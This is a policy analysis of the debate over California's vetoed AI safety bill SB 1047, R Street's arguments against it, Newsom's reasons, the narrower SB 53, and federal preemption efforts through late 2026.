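### What the opponents agreed on

Almost all of them predicted damage to innovation, and most focused on California's economy. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that it would make the state one of the least favorable places in the world, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, feared for California's position as a global hub of innovation, and NetChoice expected AI research and investment to leave the state. R Street worried more about the country, and especially about losing ground to China. Andreessen Horowitz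 told Wiener that the bill would weaken America's global technology leadership.

The warning about companies leaving is weak, because the bill applied wherever a developer had its headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply to offer a covered model to Californians. The argument about China deserves more attention, but its strength depends on how much the bill would have slowed American developers, and R Street gave no estimate.

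Many opponents also dismissed the dangers as speculative. NetChoice complained that the bill asked developers to "gaze into a crystal ball". In The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, Steven Greenhut, R Street's western region director, quoted a letter from technology groups that called the bill's mass-casualty harms "theoretical". Daniel Castro, a vice president at the technology think tank ITIF, said in its *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) that the safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation". R Street was more careful in its op-ed, conceding that AI "could pose some risk" and asking for rules based on a rational assessment. This position is better because any law meant to prevent the first catastrophe of its kind has to deal with harms that haven't happened yet.

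The fear for open-source models was also widespread, and some who voiced it had a direct stake. Brooks (2024) ran public policy at Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, he warned that a bill aimed at the largest companies might suppress open releases and hurt the independent researchers and small businesses that rely on them.

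Opponents disliked the Frontier Model Division for different reasons. R Street thought it would have too much power. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company founded by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the Division's small board would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to supervise it. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, expected the Division to lack expert staff and to face political pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI might disrupt.

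The worry about regulatory capture is stronger than R Street's objection because it doesn't exaggerate the Division's powers. A company that sold closed models would have had an obvious interest in persuading the board to set the fine-tuning threshold low enough to burden people who adapted open models.

Fewer opponents argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest companies. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* made this charge in its title. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, claimed that the bill discriminated against startups. R Street argued that legal risk would drive startups from open models to closed ones.

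### What R Street left out

The most important argument missing from R Street's op-ed was that California should leave the matter to Congress. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the governor that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI also wanted the federal government to take the lead. R Street said only that the bill's effects would "reverberate well beyond the state's borders", and did not ask Congress to act. A year later, Withrow's main demand was that Congress do so.

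R Street also missed one of the better practical objections, the lack of settled safety standards, which both Ball and Andreessen Horowitz raised. This criticism was more durable than the claims about perjury and the kill switch because the August amendments did not create any such standards.

It was right to leave out NetChoice's claim that the bill's vague definition of AI might cover photo editing and text-to-speech software. A broad definition hardly matters when the main duties apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

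The business groups demanded a veto but were open to AI regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce saw an "important and appropriate role" for government regulation, and CalChamber called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical". R Street was more willing than these groups to rely on existing law.

### Newsom's reasons

In a short veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with R Street on one major point, that the law should consider how people use an AI system and not just what it cost to build. He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is close to R Street's argument about the pacing problem.

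R Street and Newsom both disliked the size threshold, but for nearly opposite reasons. R Street expected it to catch more and more small companies. Newsom worried that it would miss dangerous models, because "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. He thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

No change to the threshold could have satisfied both R Street and Newsom. SB 1047 would have exempted a startup that spent $5 million training a model on biological data, even if the model turned out to be good at designing toxins. R Street thought exempting companies of that size was the least the bill should do, while Newsom objected that the bill didn't cover models like this one. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the model would also have covered many harmless startups. A law based on uses would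 avoid choosing a size threshold, but it could also impose duties on thousands of small firms that SB 1047 exempted.

Newsom rejected the more relaxed view of AI risk. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in national security risks. He thought an evidence-based California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. R Street had wanted the veto, but Newsom's reasons were largely different from its own, and he did not mention open-source models, perjury, developers' liability for other people's changes, or monopolies.

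Some of the bill's supporters didn't believe Newsom. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Newsom had warned about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before complaining that it covered too few models. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold. He thought the likelier explanations were concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions.

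Nobody outside Newsom's office can be sure of his motives, but his later conduct supports some of this suspicion. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed exactly a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is hard to see why he signed a law that also leaves out small models if that was his main objection to SB 1047.

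The same blogger warned opponents that they might regret their victory. Newsom clearly intended to regulate AI somehow, the blogger argued, and rules on how AI is used would accumulate. Each would add duties for the businesses that deploy AI as well as for the few companies that train the largest models.

### R Street's response to the veto

Withrow appears to have published nothing about the veto that autumn. His colleague Adam Thierer wrote the R Street Institute's immediate response, which appeared the day after the veto. Thierer called SB 1047 part of a "sweeping war on computation". He argued mainly that governments should regulate what AI systems do in the world, not their underlying capabilities. He also warned that because the bill applied to companies outside California, developers would face a confusing mass of overlapping rules if other states passed their own versions. R Street's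 op-ed had barely mentioned this problem.

As an alternative, Thierer pointed to agencies that already regulate AI in their own fields, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, with lawsuits as a backstop. These are awkward examples for someone who objects to regulation in advance, because the FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, which is much closer to a permission system than anything in SB 1047. Thierer acknowledged that such agencies might regulate too aggressively, but he preferred their narrower focus.

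Withrow quoted Newsom at length but left out the governor's statement that California might well need to act alone. He expected the federal government to take the lead on the most advanced models, while states copied Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which also worried him. He ended by recommending "humility and forbearance" to policymakers.

### Withrow's verdict in 2025

Withrow himself commented more than a year later, in The Orange County Register on 10 November 2025, prompted by another Newsom veto. In October, Newsom had rejected AB 1064, a bill to restrict minors' use of AI chatbots, saying it might amount to a total ban for them. Withrow accepted that chatbots had created real safety problems, some with tragic results, but he thought the bill would destroy useful products to deal with a specific harm.

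The op-ed, on the R Street Institute's website, mentions SB 1047 in only one clause. Withrow credited the governor's "forbearance" in vetoing both bills and called SB 1047 "even broader" than AB 1064. He did not discuss the compute threshold, open-source models or any of Newsom's reasons. SB 1047 covered a broader range of harms, but it applied to far fewer companies than a rule for every chatbot a teenager might use.

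His larger complaint was about the laws Newsom had signed on chatbots, frontier models, algorithmic pricing and AI-generated content. He warned that together they could mean "the death of AI innovation by a thousand cuts". thezvi had predicted something very close to this after the veto. R Street had asked for rules about specific applications, and most of these laws were of that kind.

The two positions are still compatible, since someone can want narrow rules and also think California has written too many of them badly. But the argument depends on the laws' total cost, which Withrow did not try to add up.

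### Does SB 53 let agencies decide what is safe?

Withrow's most specific claim was that SB 53 gives California agencies broad authority to "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe", but the law gives them no such authority.

SB 53 grew out of the veto. Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Wiener also wrote this bill, which is much narrower than SB 1047. It had passed the Senate 37 to 0 before the committee analyzed it.

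| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations, if the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No comparable ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
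| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The company chooses its own tests and decides whether to release the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, along with confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, but it cannot approve or block a product. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can make them.

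The provision closest to Withrow's claim lets the Attorney General sue a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required report or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A case about a misleading statement could become a dispute about whether a model was safe. But a court would decide it, so the state would not be acting unilaterally, and the penalty would be a fine. A $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

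R Street made a similar mistake in 2024 when it claimed that the Frontier Model Division could shut down models at its sole discretion. A fairer criticism of SB 53 would be that a company can write itself an undemanding framework and comply with it, but that is a reason to strengthen the law.

### The turn to Congress

Withrow wrote that California's new laws would govern AI products nationwide because, in practice, they apply to every American technology company unless federal law overrides them. He feared that this "California Effect" would make the country less competitive in AI. He thought the only sure way to prevent that was for Congress to pass a "light-touch" framework that would preempt, or override, most state regulation of AI.

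Withrow also doubted that Congress would act, which was why Wiener thought California had to. Legal Dive reported that after the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies faced no binding federal restrictions because of "Congress's continuing paralysis". Withrow could fairly reply that Congress's failure doesn't entitle California to set rules for other states. But if Congress blocked the state laws without agreeing on rules of its own, the US would have no specific safety rules for frontier models.

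Congress had considered something close to that in 2025. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained that a provision in the Republican budget bill would have stopped states and their cities and counties from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Withrow wrote that the attempt "narrowly failed", but the Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. His description had some basis, since the House had passed the bill containing the provision by a single vote, and the provision's supporters came close to a compromise in the Senate before the deal collapsed.

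Withrow's R Street colleague Adam Thierer made a fuller case in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He told Congress not to wait for courts to strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce, and warned of a "regulatory cacophony".

A week after Withrow's op-ed, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to preempt state AI laws, this time in the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump supported it, but Reason (2025) reported that Republican Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy considered it federal overreach, and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for it.

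Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration turned to the courts. In a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the Attorney General set up a team to challenge state AI laws.

The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law itself compels discrimination and so violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would help little against SB 53, which is about catastrophic risks and doesn't tell companies how to treat different groups of people.

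Only Congress could enact the general preemption Withrow wanted, and WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, acknowledged that this would take votes from both parties. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

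On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national rules for developers of the most advanced models, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. After the SB 1047 veto two years earlier, Thierer had approvingly quoted Obernolte as an opponent of rules that focus on "mechanisms" instead of outcomes, yet Obernolte's bill includes an audit requirement that SB 53 lacks.

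Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). R Street had accused SB 1047 of requiring the state's permission at every turn. A federal power to block models would fit that description better than anything in SB 1047, so Withrow might get preemption only by accepting a stricter law than the state laws he wants to override.

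Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the negotiators had no consensus behind them and that Trump still opposed regulation. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, which they think could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws, and SB 53 remained in force.
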